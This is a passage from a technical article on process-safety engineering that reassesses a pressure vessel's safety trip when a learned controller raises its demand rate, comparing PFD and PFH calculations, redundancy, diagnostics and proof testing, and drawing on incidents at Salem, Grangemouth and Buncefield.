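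At first, the accident rate rises with the demand rate, because more demands occur while both channels are failed. A demand that occurs while only one channel is failed causes no accident, because the other channel acts. If the plant then checks both channels, it can repair the failed one long before the next test. More frequent demands therefore shorten single failures and make double failures rarer. Eventually, most of the remaining exposure comes from the time repairs take. The accident rate then levels off if the process stops whenever both channels are known to have failed, and rises again if it keeps running.

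If repairs take no time, averaging over the test interval as before gives

hazard rate ≈ (2λ²/δ) × [1 + e^(−δτ) − 2(1 − e^(−δτ)) / (δτ)]

This peaks at about 2.7 demands per test interval. For quarterly tests, that is 11 demands a year, close to the vessel's ten.

Both standard approximations are inaccurate near the peak. The low-demand formula, δ(λτ)²/3 without repair time, gives too high a result because it leaves out the failures that demands reveal. The high-demand formula that Eisinger and colleagues use gives too low a result because it assumes that demands reveal every failure almost at once, so that only the repair time matters. They call this the PFH formula, but PFH would be much higher if it were calculated with failures hidden until the next proof test. Their warning that PFH underestimates the risk therefore applies to calculations that already rely on demands to find failures.

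According to Tveit, neither approximation works between about 20 and 200 demands per mean time to failure, given the same test interval and repair time as for the single channel. At the vessel's failure rate, this would be 0.7 to 7 demands a year, which includes the boundary between the modes. The low-demand formula may fail even below 20 demands, since without repair time its result is already about 2.5 times too high at 20.

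The peak is higher when tests are further apart, and it disappears when tests are very frequent or repairs very slow. Tveit also simulated a system in which two of three channels must work, and found the same shape at a higher hazard rate. When one repair crew looked after these channels and 20 other components, the peak disappeared because failed channels waited longer for repair.

These two- and three-channel results all assume that the channels fail independently. Eisinger and colleagues leave common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several channels together, for later work. Hokstad finds that his single-channel results also apply to common-cause failures, which can hide the peak completely. Suppose the vessel had two complete channels and 10% of each channel's failures disabled both. At ten demands a year, independent double failures would cause at most 9 × 10⁻⁵ accidents a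 year. Common-cause failures would cause 2.3 × 10⁻³ a year, which is a tenth of the single-channel rate and at least 25 times the rate from independent double failures.

In their model of two relief valves, Alizadeh and Sriramula also assume that 10% of failures have a common cause. The second valve lowers the PFD from 9.55 × 10⁻³ to 7.13 × 10⁻⁴. They report a hazard rate of 2.98 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour, about 40 times lower than with one valve. However, with the demand duration they used for one valve, their equations give about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, only ten times lower than with one valve. One would also expect a tenfold reduction if one failure in ten disables both valves.

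## What has to be recalculated and rebuilt when the mode changes

At ten demands a year, the vessel's single-channel safety function leads to about 23 times as many accidents as the design allows. An engineer therefore has to reassess it, starting with the reliability target, which was based on one demand in ten years.

### The new target and the achieved figure

The tolerable hazard rate is still 10⁻³ a year, because an accident is just as bad when demands are frequent. For PFDavg, the engineer divides this rate by the demand rate to get the target, which falls from 10⁻² at 0.1 demands a year to 10⁻⁴ at ten. For PFH, the engineer assumes that every dangerous failure leads to an accident, so the target is the tolerable hazard rate expressed per hour, 10⁻³ / 8,760 = 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, whatever the demand rate.

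| Measure | Target at ten demands a year | SIL of the target | Achieved | SIL achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFDavg | 10⁻⁴ | 3 | 4.5 × 10⁻³ | 2 |
| PFH, per hour | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |

The function misses the first target by a factor of 45 and the second by a factor of 36. Measured by PFH, it drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1 because the quarterly tests no longer count. HSE restricts its simple PFD equations to low-demand mode, so the first row of the table is also outside their intended use.

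The PFD and PFH targets differ by one SIL because the two scales match only near one demand a year. Above that rate, each tenfold increase in demands makes the PFD target one level stricter but doesn't change the PFH target.

The SIL alone is too coarse a target. A PFH just under 10⁻⁶ per hour would still count as SIL 2, but it would allow almost nine times the tolerable hazard rate. The vessel's specification therefore has to include the target PFH of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

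Before rebuilding anything, the engineer should check how many of the ten demands are dangerous. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), a technical specification for machinery, allows engineers to choose the mode by counting only the demands that would cause harm if the safety function did not act. If the vessel could withstand 31 bar and its demands came from ordinary fluctuation, only about 0.1 a year would count, and the function would stay in low-demand mode. The specification does not apply to process plants, and the plant would need good evidence of how high the pressure would have risen without the trip. The rest of the reassessment treats all ten demands as dangerous.

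### Credit for the next layer of protection

The vessel's target does not account for any protection that would act if the trip failed, such as a relief valve. The engineer can include that protection through layer of protection analysis (LOPA), but has to start the calculation in a different place.

The usual LOPA calculation starts from the causes of the demands, so it overstates the hazard rate when demands are frequent. King therefore leaves out those causes and every protection that acts before the function. King's calculation treats the function's dangerous failure as the initiating event and multiplies its rate by the failure probabilities of the layers that act afterwards.

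For the vessel, the initiating event is a trip failure, which happens 0.036 times a year. If the relief valve fails to open once in 100 times, the hazard rate is at most 0.036 × 0.01 = 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ a year, which is within the limit, so the plant could keep its single channel. The relief valve stays in low-demand mode because it has to act only about once in 28 years.

This works only if the relief valve is large enough for the full gas feed and independent of the trip. Jahanian (2025) notes in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* that LOPA requires the layers to be independent of each other and of the initiating event. For example, if the pressure transmitter and the relief valve shared a pipe connection to the vessel, one blockage could disable both. The plant also has to repair the trip as soon as the relief valve has opened. If it restarts with the shutdown valve still seized,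 the same failure will send the next demand to the relief valve too.

### A flare drum with two to twenty demands a year

Lundteigen and colleagues apply both measures to a drum that collects gas from process equipment before it goes to a flare. The drum's outlet is normally closed. When the pressure reaches the trip setpoint, the safety function opens a valve to the flare. If the safety function fails, a mechanical safety element should open at a slightly higher pressure. The accident they consider is the outlet staying closed when it should open, which they tolerate once in 10,000 years.

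The safety function is a single channel with the same failure rates as the vessel's. The expected rate is two to five demands a year, and higher rates are included for illustration. The required PFD values imply that the mechanical element fails one time in 100, so the safety function may fail on demand at most 10⁻² times a year.

| Demands a year | Required PFDavg | SIL by PFDavg | Proof tests needed a year | Required PFH, per hour |
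|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 2 | 3.6 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5 | 2 × 10⁻³ | 2 | 9.0 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 | 1 × 10⁻³ | 2 | 18.0 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 20 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 | 35.9 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The number of tests rises in step with the number of demands, at 1.8 tests per demand. To see why, let H be the allowance of 10⁻² a year and D the demand rate. Setting λτ/2 equal to H/D gives

tests per demand = 1 / (Dτ) = λ / (2H)

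With λ at 0.036 a year, this is 1.8 tests per demand. If the tolerable hazard rate were ten times lower, it would be 18 tests per demand, or 359 tests a year at 20 demands a year. Lundteigen and colleagues add that such frequent tests would probably wear the equipment and make it less reliable.

The single channel's PFH of 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour is 3.6 times the required maximum, but they do not check it against that requirement. The actual and required PFH are both in the SIL 1 band, so an engineer who compared only the SILs would miss the shortfall.

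The single channel also fails on the PFD route, but for a different reason. Under the IEC 61511 requirements that Lundteigen and colleagues reproduce, a SIL 2 function in high-demand mode must keep working after one hardware fault. A single channel cannot do that, however often technicians test it.

### Choosing between PFD and PFH

King argues that PFD leads to over-engineering when demands are frequent. In his flare drum case, there are about 22 demands a year and the tolerable hazard rate is 10⁻⁶ a year. A bursting disc and a rupture pin valve back up the safety function, each failing once in 100 demands, and King applies a further factor of 0.2. The safety function can therefore fail at most 0.05 times a year, or 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, which is SIL 1. The low-demand calculation requires a PFDavg of 2.3 × 10⁻³, which is SIL 2. King points out that SIL 2 is unnecessary here and costs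 more to design, install and maintain.

The vessel's hardware would support King's argument. With a PFH of 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, it would meet his PFH target without any testing. To meet his PFD target, it would need about eight tests a year, and IEC 61511 would require a second channel because that target is SIL 2.

PFH has the opposite weakness, as the flare drum example from Lundteigen and colleagues shows. With 1.8 tests per demand, tests would find about 77% of hidden failures before a demand arrived. The full hazard-rate formula, with the mechanical element included, gives 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ accidents a year, which is within the limit of 10⁻⁴. The PFH calculation leaves out those tests and gives 3.6 × 10⁻⁴. PFD is also slightly pessimistic here, since 1.4 tests per demand would be enough by the full formula.

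Both objections are correct, and which one matters depends on how λ compares with H. In King's case, the vessel's hardware would fail less often than the function is allowed to, so no demand rate could make it exceed the limit and a PFD calculation would only add cost. In the other flare drum, λ is 3.6 times H, and testing somewhat more often than demands occur is enough to keep the function within the limit. For the vessel, λ is 36 times H. Technicians would have to test the trip every two days, so the plant needs different hardware or another layer of protection.

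The full formula gives the best estimate of the hazard rate in all three cases, but the engineer still needs PFD or PFH to assign a SIL. The SIL affects the failure rate, and Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Functional Safety* that it also determines how strict the requirements are for hardware architecture, software and working procedures. PFH seems the better basis for the SIL of a function with frequent demands, as long as the engineer also checks the hazard rate and doesn't treat PFH as a reason to stop testing.

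### Hardware fault tolerance

Hardware fault tolerance is the number of hardware faults a safety function can have and still act. It is zero for a single channel and one for two channels if either can act alone. The minimum in the 2016 edition of IEC 61511, as Lundteigen and colleagues report it, depends on the mode only at SIL 2.

| SIL | Minimum in low-demand mode | Minimum in high-demand or continuous mode |
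|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |

The vessel needs a fault tolerance of one whether its target is expressed as PFH (SIL 2) or PFD (SIL 3). Doubling only the valve, which causes most of the failures, would not be enough, because the minimum applies separately to the sensors, the logic solver and the final elements. It would also leave the PFH at about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, mostly from the single transmitter.

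Lundteigen explains that the minimum limits how much a designer can rely on the calculated failure probability, which can be too low if the failure rates are optimistic.

The fault tolerance required for high-demand SIL 2 functions depends on the standard, however. In *SIL Requirements*, the controller maker Rockwell Automation calls for a fault tolerance of one under IEC 61511, but zero under the machinery standard IEC 62061. A plant could therefore need to add redundant hardware to a function that a machine builder could leave unchanged.

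IEC 61508-2, the hardware part of the general standard, offers two ways to set the minimum. Route 2H requires extensive field failure data and has the same minimums as the table above. Route 1H uses the safe failure fraction, the share of failures that are either safe or dangerous but detected. For SIL 2 without a second device, a simple device such as a valve needs a fraction of at least 60%, and a complex device such as a programmable controller needs at least 90%. The Route 1H tables in Lundteigen's text do not distinguish between modes, but a higher demand rate can still change the result if diagnostics can no longer be counted.

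### Doubling the vessel's trip

Suppose the plant adds a second transmitter, a second logic solver and a second shutdown valve in series with the first. Either channel can now stop the feed. If 5% of each channel's dangerous failures have a common cause that disables both, the PFH has two parts:

PFH ≈ βλ + [(1 − β)λ]² τ

Here β is the common-cause share. The first part is the rate at which one event disables both channels. The second comes from independent failures. The probability that both channels fail independently within one test interval is about [(1 − β)λτ]², and dividing by τ gives a rate per hour. With the vessel's figures,

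0.05 × 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ = 2.05 × 10⁻⁷

(0.95 × 4.1 × 10⁻⁶)² × 2,190 = 0.33 × 10⁻⁷

The sum is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 2.1 × 10⁻³ a year. The function now falls within the SIL 2 band and meets the minimum fault tolerance, but its failure rate is still twice the tolerable hazard rate.

Common-cause failures account for 86% of the total, which limits what other improvements can achieve. Adding a third channel would not help in this simple model, because the same 5% of failures would disable all three.

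| Design | PFH, per hour | Highest hazard rate, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.6 × 10⁻² |
| Two channels, 10% common-cause failures | 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.9 × 10⁻³ |
| Two channels, 5% | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻³ |
| Two channels, 5%, monthly tests | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻³ |
| Two channels, 5%, parts that fail half as often | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two channels, 1.5% | 9.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
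| Single channel with a relief valve that fails once in 100 times | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ |

To meet the limit with two channels, the plant would have to halve the failure rate of the parts or reduce the common-cause share to just under 2%. Valves of different designs, separate air supplies and different maintenance crews might reduce the share, but a designer would need good reasons to claim such a low figure. If a suitable relief valve is already in place, taking credit for it achieves more than adding a second channel and costs less.

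PFH is again somewhat pessimistic, because quarterly tests would find some common-cause failures before a demand. The full formula gives the doubled function a hazard rate of about 1.3 × 10⁻³ a year at ten demands a year, which is still above the limit. Reducing the demands to six a year would bring it just within the limit. The calculated PFH would stay the same, so a plant relying on it would see no reason to make the learned controller less aggressive.

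A second channel also roughly doubles the number of spurious trips, since a false signal in either channel can stop the feed. For the sensors, the plant could install three transmitters and require any two to agree before the feed stops. The function would still tolerate one failed transmitter, and a single false reading would no longer stop production.

### How fast diagnostics have to run

The vessel's failure rate leaves out detected failures, on the assumption that the diagnostics find them before a demand. When demands become more frequent, that assumption needs checking.

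exida's *Properly Assessing Diagnostic Credit in Safety Instrumented Functions* gives the rule from the 2010 edition of IEC 61508-2 for high-demand mode. A function earns full credit if its diagnostics run at least 100 times as often as demands occur and a detected failure automatically shuts the process down. If they run less often than that, it earns none. exida's *Mode (High Demand)*, a glossary entry, adds that a function with slower diagnostics then counts as continuous mode.

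At ten demands a year, the diagnostics have to run 1,000 times a year, or about every nine hours. Electronic self-tests in a transmitter or logic solver typically run far more often, so they would still qualify for credit. A shutdown valve is harder to test automatically. The usual method, a partial-stroke test, moves the valve part of the way and back, and few plants would want to do that to a large valve every nine hours.

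Suppose the vessel's valve has an automatic partial-stroke test once a day. Of the valve's failures, 55% are safe, 25% are dangerous but detected by the test, and 20% are dangerous and undetected. The safe failure fraction is 80%, so under Route 1H a single valve is enough for SIL 2. But at ten demands a year, the test runs only 36.5 times per demand, too few for it to be credited. The safe failure fraction drops to 55%, and the plant needs a second valve. The PFH calculation must also count the 25% as undetected, which more than doubles the valve's contribution.

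exida considers the factor of 100 excessive, and a simple calculation supports that view. If failures and demands occur at random and the diagnostics run r times per demand, the share of detectable failures that they find before the next demand is

r × (1 − e^(−1/r))

| Diagnostic runs per demand | Detectable failures found before a demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 79% |
| 10 | 95% |
| 25 | 98% |
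| 100 | 99.5% |

The valve's daily test would find almost 99% of its detectable failures before a demand occurs, although the standard gives it no credit. The formula agrees closely with J. Bukowski's result, which gives a partial credit of 78% to diagnostics that run only twice as often as demands occur. Bukowski's colleague William Goble of exida reported that result before its presentation at a reliability conference in January 2017. Goble also explained that exida, as an accredited certification body, had to keep enforcing the factor of 100 until it could justify a different requirement in a peer-reviewed paper.

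Since the 2016 edition of the machinery standard ISO 13849-1, 25 tests per demand can be enough instead of 100, according to *SISTEMA Cookbook 4*, a guide from the German accident insurers' association (DGUV). By the formula, this reduction loses less than two percentage points. The rule for process plants may also change, because the DPS catalogue entry lists new requirements for diagnostic functions in the draft third edition of IEC 61508-2.

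Under another condition in IEC 61508-2, quoted in exida's *Frequently Asked Question*, engineers can take credit for diagnostics only if the time between diagnostic tests plus the repair time is shorter than the restoration time used in the calculation. If they assume a restoration time of 24 hours, a weekly test doesn't qualify. This condition suits a function with two channels, where the second protects the vessel while technicians repair the first.

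With two transmitters, the logic solver can also compare their readings continuously and detect when one drifts. But if the same cause makes both read low by the same amount, the readings still agree and the fault stays hidden. The comparison therefore mainly reduces the contribution from independent failures, which is already a small part of the doubled function's PFH.

### What happens to the proof tests

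Stopping the quarterly tests would raise the hazard rate of the vessel's single channel at ten demands a year from 2.3 × 10⁻² towards 3.6 × 10⁻² a year. The calculated PFH would stay the same, because the PFH of a single channel does not depend on the test interval. An engineer who looks only at PFH could therefore wrongly conclude that the tests are no longer necessary.

Engineers average PFH over a period T, after which they assume the equipment is as good as new. Lundteigen and colleagues find no rule in IEC 61511 for the length of T. The machinery standard IEC 62061 ties T to the useful life of the components, which can be up to 20 years. The formulas in IEC 61508 assume at most one failure of each subsystem during T, so they are unsuitable for periods in which failures become likely.

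Such a long period can even make a single channel look better. If an engineer puts T = 20 years into the formula that divides the probability of failure by the period, the vessel's PFH falls from 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The formula counts only the first failure, so a channel that failed in year three adds nothing more in the other 17 years.

For a doubled function, Lundteigen and colleagues consider the effect of the test interval T negligible once common-cause failures are included. For the vessel, this is roughly true if the plant changes from quarterly to monthly tests. With yearly tests, however, the PFH is about 40% higher than with quarterly tests, at 3.0 × 10⁻³ a year. With no tests for 20 years, it would be about 1.4 × 10⁻² a year, nearly seven times the quarterly value, and the function would drop back to SIL 1. Tests reduce the PFH by finding the first failed channel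 before the second one fails.

They also recommend a testing strategy that combines regular proof tests with credit for successful responses to demands, and they call for industry guidance on calculating that credit. At the vessel, technicians could check after every trip whether both valves had closed. This would reveal when one valve had failed and the other had worked. But even if such checks revealed every single-channel failure, they would lower the doubled function's hazard rate only from about 1.3 × 10⁻³ to 1.2 × 10⁻³ a year, because they can reveal a common-cause failure only after it has made the function fail on a demand.

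A partial-stroke test that runs too infrequently to count as a diagnostic can still be useful as a proof test. Risknowlogy's *Proof Test or Diagnostic Test* classifies an automatic monthly stroke test as a proof test and notes that it does not confirm full closure. If a monthly test on the vessel's original single valve found 60% of its hidden failures, it would reduce the hazard rate at ten demands a year from 2.3 × 10⁻² to about 1.8 × 10⁻² a year.

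### Certificates for one mode only

A design that meets the new target may still use devices certified only for low-demand mode. Intertek warns manufacturers that certifying a product for one mode may limit its applications. When a plant's demand rate rises, that limit can apply to equipment already installed and working.

The certificate *Zertifikat SIL 2 REVO Pneumatischen Schwenkantrieb* covers a XOMOX pneumatic valve actuator that moves to its safe position by spring force. It specifies low-demand operation and a hardware fault tolerance of zero. The dangerous undetected failure rate is 1.71 × 10⁻⁷ per hour with a diagnostic test and 2.90 × 10⁻⁷ without one. If a higher demand rate made the test too slow to be credited, the calculation would use the second rate, which is 70% higher.

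The same figures give a safe failure fraction of about 53% with the diagnostic test. Under Route 1H, a single simple device with a fraction below 60% reaches only SIL 1, so the SIL 2 rating probably relies on Route 2H. In high-demand mode, Route 2H would require a second actuator for SIL 2.

The engineer has to check the certificate of every device in the function, including the mode it covers, the diagnostics it assumes and the route used to establish the SIL. If a certificate covers only low-demand mode, the plant can ask the manufacturer for evidence that the device is suitable for frequent demands, or replace the device. The certificate's failure rates may not hold for a valve that closes ten times a year instead of once in ten years, so a low PFH calculated from them does not show that the valve is suitable.

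## When demands wear the equipment or do not arrive at random

At ten demands a year, the vessel's shutdown valve closes as often in one year as its designer expected in a hundred. The calculations so far assume that the failure rate is the same at both demand rates, and that demands arrive at random, regardless of the safety function's condition. A learned controller can undermine both assumptions. Frequent demands also have a benefit, because each successful trip shows that the function was working.

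### Counting demands as tests

Jin and colleagues worked out how much credit a plant can take for this. Their method is for equipment that also does routine work, so that most demands are non-critical. For a single component that rarely fails,

PFD ≈ θλ/D + (1 − θ)λτ/2

Here θ is the share of hidden failures that a demand can reveal, D is the rate of non-critical demands and τ is the time between full proof tests. The first term covers the failures that demands reveal, and the second covers those that only a proof test can reveal.

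Suppose operators close the vessel's shutdown valve about 12 times a year, at irregular times, to clean a filter. Each closure reveals 80% of the valve's hidden failures but misses others, such as leaks. With one full proof test a year, the valve's PFD is 1.7 × 10⁻³ + 2.6 × 10⁻³ = 4.4 × 10⁻³. The closures reduce the PFD by two thirds, from 1.3 × 10⁻², but four proof tests a year without closures would reduce it further, to 3.3 × 10⁻³.

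Demands at random times are also less useful than the same number of evenly spaced tests. The average time since the last test is half an interval when tests are regular, but the average time since the last demand is a full average interval when demands are random, because a given moment is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. Jin and colleagues considered two ways of averaging over the gaps and recommended the one with the higher result, to allow for uncertainty. If demands are random, the higher result is also the correct average over time.

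The difference is larger for redundant equipment. Jin and colleagues give the example of three pressure transmitters, of which two must work. Each fails at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and demands occur four times a year on average. Without proof tests, they calculate a PFD of 6.8 × 10⁻⁴. Regular quarterly tests would give 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, nearly six times lower. The example leaves out common-cause failures. If 5% of failures disabled all three transmitters, the PFD without proof tests would rise to about 1.2 × 10⁻³, moving from the SIL 3 band to SIL 2.

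The calculation also requires inspecting all three transmitters after every demand. When two working devices are enough, a successful response does not show whether the third one worked.

An incident at the Salem 1 nuclear reactor in New Jersey shows why the inspection matters. Two circuit breakers in series could each shut the reactor down by opening. On 22 February 1983, both failed to open on a valid signal. Operators shut the reactor down by hand, and according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the investigation focused on why they had done so and missed the breaker failure. Three days later, both breakers failed again. The plant's owner recognised the first failure only on 26 February, when questions from an NRC team led it to re-examine the computer printout. *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01*, a report on the follow-up, mentions earlier cases in which only one breaker of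 a pair had failed. The reactor still shuts down in such cases, so the demand looks like a complete success.

Jin and colleagues give no credit for critical demands. A failed response to a critical demand reveals the failure only by causing an accident or placing a demand on the next layer of protection. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2010), in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, likewise object that a real demand reveals the failure too late. They accept that shutdown records might replace some manual tests, provided the records contain the same information as a test and technicians separately test whatever the shutdown did not activate.

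A real demand can reveal failures that proof tests miss. Hauge and colleagues mention a valve that closes during tests but not against high process pressure, because its actuator is too weak.

### Are the controller's excursions tests?

The vessel's definition treats every rise to 30 bar as a critical demand, so a learned controller's excursions don't count as tests of the valve. This is stricter than necessary if the vessel can withstand 31 bar, because nearly all demands from ordinary fluctuation are then harmless and can reveal a failed valve before a dangerous demand arrives. At ten such demands a year, counting the harmless ones as tests halves the vessel's hazard rate, from 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ a year. If the demands come from upsets, which pass 31 bar more often, the hazard rate falls by only a third, from 1.2 × 10⁻² to 8.4 × 10⁻³ a year.

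The credit depends on somebody noticing that the valve stayed open while the pressure fell on its own. A good outcome makes the failure easy to miss, as it did at Salem. If nobody notices, the function stays out of action until a test finds the failure or a dangerous demand arrives.

The credit also depends on the controller. If retraining cuts the excursions from ten a year to two, the average time between these informal tests grows fivefold. Jin and colleagues suggest setting a maximum time between demands, after which staff carry out a proof test. They also warn against designs that rely on frequent spurious trips to look reliable. It seems right to apply the same caution to a learned controller and count its excursions as critical until there is evidence that they are harmless.

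### Wear from frequent trips

Jin and colleagues assume a constant failure rate, but they suggest borrowing a method from the machinery standard ISO 13849 where frequent operation adds stress. That standard describes wear by B10D, the number of operations after which 10% of components have failed dangerously. Wear then adds approximately

0.1 × D / B10D

dangerous failures a year, where D is now the number of operations a year.

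Suppose the vessel's shutdown valve has a B10D of 1,000 closures. Ten closures a year add 0.001 failures a year to the function's 0.036, an increase of about 3%. A hundred closures a year add 28%. If the B10D is only 100, ten closures a year add 28% and a hundred nearly quadruple the failure rate. At a hundred demands a year, the hazard rate would then be 0.13 a year, or one accident in about eight years instead of 29.

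Because wear makes λ rise with the number of demands, the hazard rate no longer has a fixed upper limit. At ten demands a year, however, the effect is small unless the valve can withstand very few closures. Occasional movement may help a valve that would otherwise stick after years without moving. The greater uncertainty is whether a B10D measured in gentle laboratory cycles applies to a valve that slams shut against full flow.

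A second channel offers less protection against wear than against independent failures. Both shutdown valves close at every trip, so they may wear out at about the same time. Wear disabled both breakers at Salem, but NRC's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant* attributes the wear to improper maintenance of the relays that release the breakers, so the case is not evidence that frequent demands caused the failures.

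### The hazards of restarting

The plant has to restart after a trip. Hauge and colleagues point out that even a spurious trip can lead to flaring and to the potential hazards of a start-up.

According to *BP Grangemouth* (2003), an official investigation report, operators at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland tried 19 times in 11 weeks, or at a rate of about 90 times a year, to start a catalytic cracker, a unit that turns heavy oil into fuels. On 10 June 2000, during the next restart, a pipe branch broke minutes after operators began transferring liquid between two columns. The escaping hydrocarbons caught fire, but nobody was hurt.

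The investigators found that the branch had failed through fatigue. Each start-up changes the temperature and pressure of the pipework, which adds to the cyclic stress. But the branch had also lost its support in an earlier modification, and its joint was not the type shown in the original drawings. The laboratory could not tell whether the fatigue had built up slowly in normal operation or quickly during start-ups and shutdowns. The shutdowns came from technical problems and losses of steam and power, and the investigators did not attribute them to overactive trips. The case shows how frequent restarts can expose a weakness elsewhere in the plant, but gives no figure for the risk per restart.

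If one in 10,000 restarts of the vessel leads to an accident, ten restarts a year cause 10⁻³ accidents a year, equal to the entire tolerable hazard rate for overpressure. This accident rate grows in proportion to the number of trips. A more reliable safety function does not reduce it, and a second channel that adds spurious trips increases it.

### Bypassing a trip that acts too often

Operators who lose production to frequent trips have a reason to disable the safety function or raise its setpoint. Another accident at Grangemouth, on 22 March 1987, involved a disabled trip. In the refinery's hydrocracker, liquid flowed from a separator at 155 bar through control valves to a second separator at 9 bar. If the first separator ran empty, high-pressure gas would flow into the second. A trip on extra-low liquid level should have closed the valves, but it had been out of action for years.

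That morning the plant was on standby after a temperature trip that operators thought was spurious. The first separator drained, and gas broke through into the second and burst it. The second separator's relief valve was too small for such a flow. The explosion killed a contractor.

HSE's 1989 report, *The fires and explosion at BP Oil Grangemouth Refinery Ltd*, gives three possible reasons why somebody had disconnected the trip. Swirling liquid often set it off spuriously, which disrupted production. Staff may have thought it belonged to a disused turbine, or operators may have wanted to drain the separator completely. Clean Hydrogen Partnership's *Explosion and fire refinery*, an entry in an incident database, attributes the disconnection to too many spurious trips. HSE's later summary, *The Hydrocracker Explosion and Fire at BP Oil, Grangemouth Refinery*, instead links it to a plant modification.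 Frequent trips are therefore a plausible but unconfirmed cause. Operators had also stopped believing the extra-low-level alarm, whose light stayed on for many months until the bulbs failed.

Even a short bypass matters when demands are frequent. Suppose operators bypass the vessel's trip for a total of 24 hours a year. At ten demands a year, an average of 0.027 demands a year occur during the bypass, and each one causes an accident. This is more than the 0.023 accidents a year from all hidden failures. At the original 0.1 demands a year, the same bypass would cause 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ accidents a year. Both bypass figures would be higher if operators used the bypass mainly when the trip is most active.

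Raising the setpoint reduces demands, but a controller that earns more at higher pressure can cancel the reduction by raising the normal pressure. With a normal pressure of 25.86 bar, demands caused by fluctuation fall from ten to 1.1 a year when the trip moves from 30 to 30.5 bar. If the controller then raises the normal pressure by half a bar too, the demand rate returns to ten a year, and the number of rises that would pass 31 bar without the trip goes from 0.1 to 1.1 a year.

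### When demands and failures go together

The low-demand formula assumes that a demand is no more likely when the function has failed than when it works. Without that assumption, conditional probability gives

hazard rate = PFDavg × demand rate while the function is failed

If demands arrive five times as often as average while the function is failed, accidents happen five times as often as the formula predicts.

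Suppose the vessel receives one demand a year on average and runs on a waxy feed 5% of the time. The wax makes the pressure unstable, so half of all demands occur during that 5%. It also makes the shutdown valve stick, so half of the function's time in a failed state falls in the same periods.

| Feed | Share of the year | Demands, per year of such operation | Share of the failed time |
|---|---|---|---|
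| Waxy | 5% | 10 | 50% |
| Normal | 95% | 0.53 | 50% |

The demand rate while the function is failed is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.53 = 5.3 a year. With a PFDavg of 4.5 × 10⁻³, the hazard rate is 2.4 × 10⁻² a year. Multiplying the two averages gives only 4.5 × 10⁻³ a year, even though both are accurate. The valve might also pass every proof test on normal feed.

HSE describes a similar connection at the hydrocracker. In cold weather, wax could block the small pipes leading to the level switches. On standby, it could also solidify in the lines between the separators, so operators sometimes opened the control valves by hand to keep those lines clear. The same conditions could therefore both cause the level to fall and stop the switches from detecting it. HSE lists this practice of opening the valves by hand among the possible reasons why the valve was open on the day of the explosion.

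### A sensor shared by controller and safety function

The link is strongest when one fault causes both the demand and the failed response. Suppose the vessel's control system and safety function shared one pressure transmitter, and its reading stuck slightly below the controller's target. The controller would keep closing the outlet valve to raise the pressure, because the reading would not change. The real pressure would pass 30 bar while the safety function still received the stuck reading.

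The transmitter has 0.0088 dangerous undetected failures a year. If half of them had this effect, they would cause 0.0044 accidents a year, about ten times the hazard rate in the original design. This accident rate does not depend on how often other demands occur. More frequent proof tests would hardly reduce it, because the demand follows the failure within hours.

Gradual drift is harder to notice. If a shared transmitter drifts until it reads 1 bar low, the controller runs the vessel 1 bar higher than intended and the trip acts at a true pressure of 31 bar. The recorded operating margin and the number of trips stay the same. Two separate transmitters can go wrong in the same way if they share a blocked pipe connection or a calibration mistake.

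*Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major-hazard sites, describes how a stuck gauge had both effects at the Buncefield oil depot in England on 11 December 2005. Staff relied on the gauge's alarms to tell them when a tank was nearly full. The gauge stuck at 03:05 while petrol was flowing in, and because all three alarms used its reading, none could sound. Petrol was overflowing by 05:37, and the vapour exploded shortly after 06:00, injuring more than 40 people.

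A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow automatically. It was out of action because its installers had not fitted the padlock that kept its test lever in the working position. They thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering. Because the switch was separate, the stuck gauge could not disable it, but it could still fail unnoticed.

The gauge had stuck 14 times in the 102 days up to the explosion, a rate of about 50 a year. Whenever it stuck during filling and staff did not notice, the level could rise until it placed a demand on the switch. Supervisors sometimes logged the sticking as a fault, and the operations manager did not know how often it happened.

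### Demands that cluster after retraining

Clustering alone does not raise the accident rate of a single channel. If all ten of the vessel's yearly demands came in one randomly chosen week, the probability that the function had already failed when the first arrived would be about 4.5 × 10⁻³. The plant would repair the function after any accident, so the later demands would add almost nothing to the hazard rate. That rate would be about 4.5 × 10⁻³ a year, compared with 2.3 × 10⁻² for demands spread over the year.

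The cluster of demands may come at a bad time. A plant might put a retrained controller into service after its yearly maintenance shutdown, when a maintenance error may still be undiscovered. Hauge and colleagues give the examples of a trip left in override and a sensor valve left closed.

Suppose one maintenance shutdown in 50 leaves the vessel's trip in override, and a week passes before anyone notices. This raises PFDavg only from 4.5 × 10⁻³ to 4.9 × 10⁻³. But if the retrained controller causes five demands in the first week after the shutdown, one will almost certainly occur while the trip is in override. This adds about 0.02 accidents a year, nearly as many as hidden failures cause when ten demands a year are evenly spread.

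### Learning what the safety function tolerates

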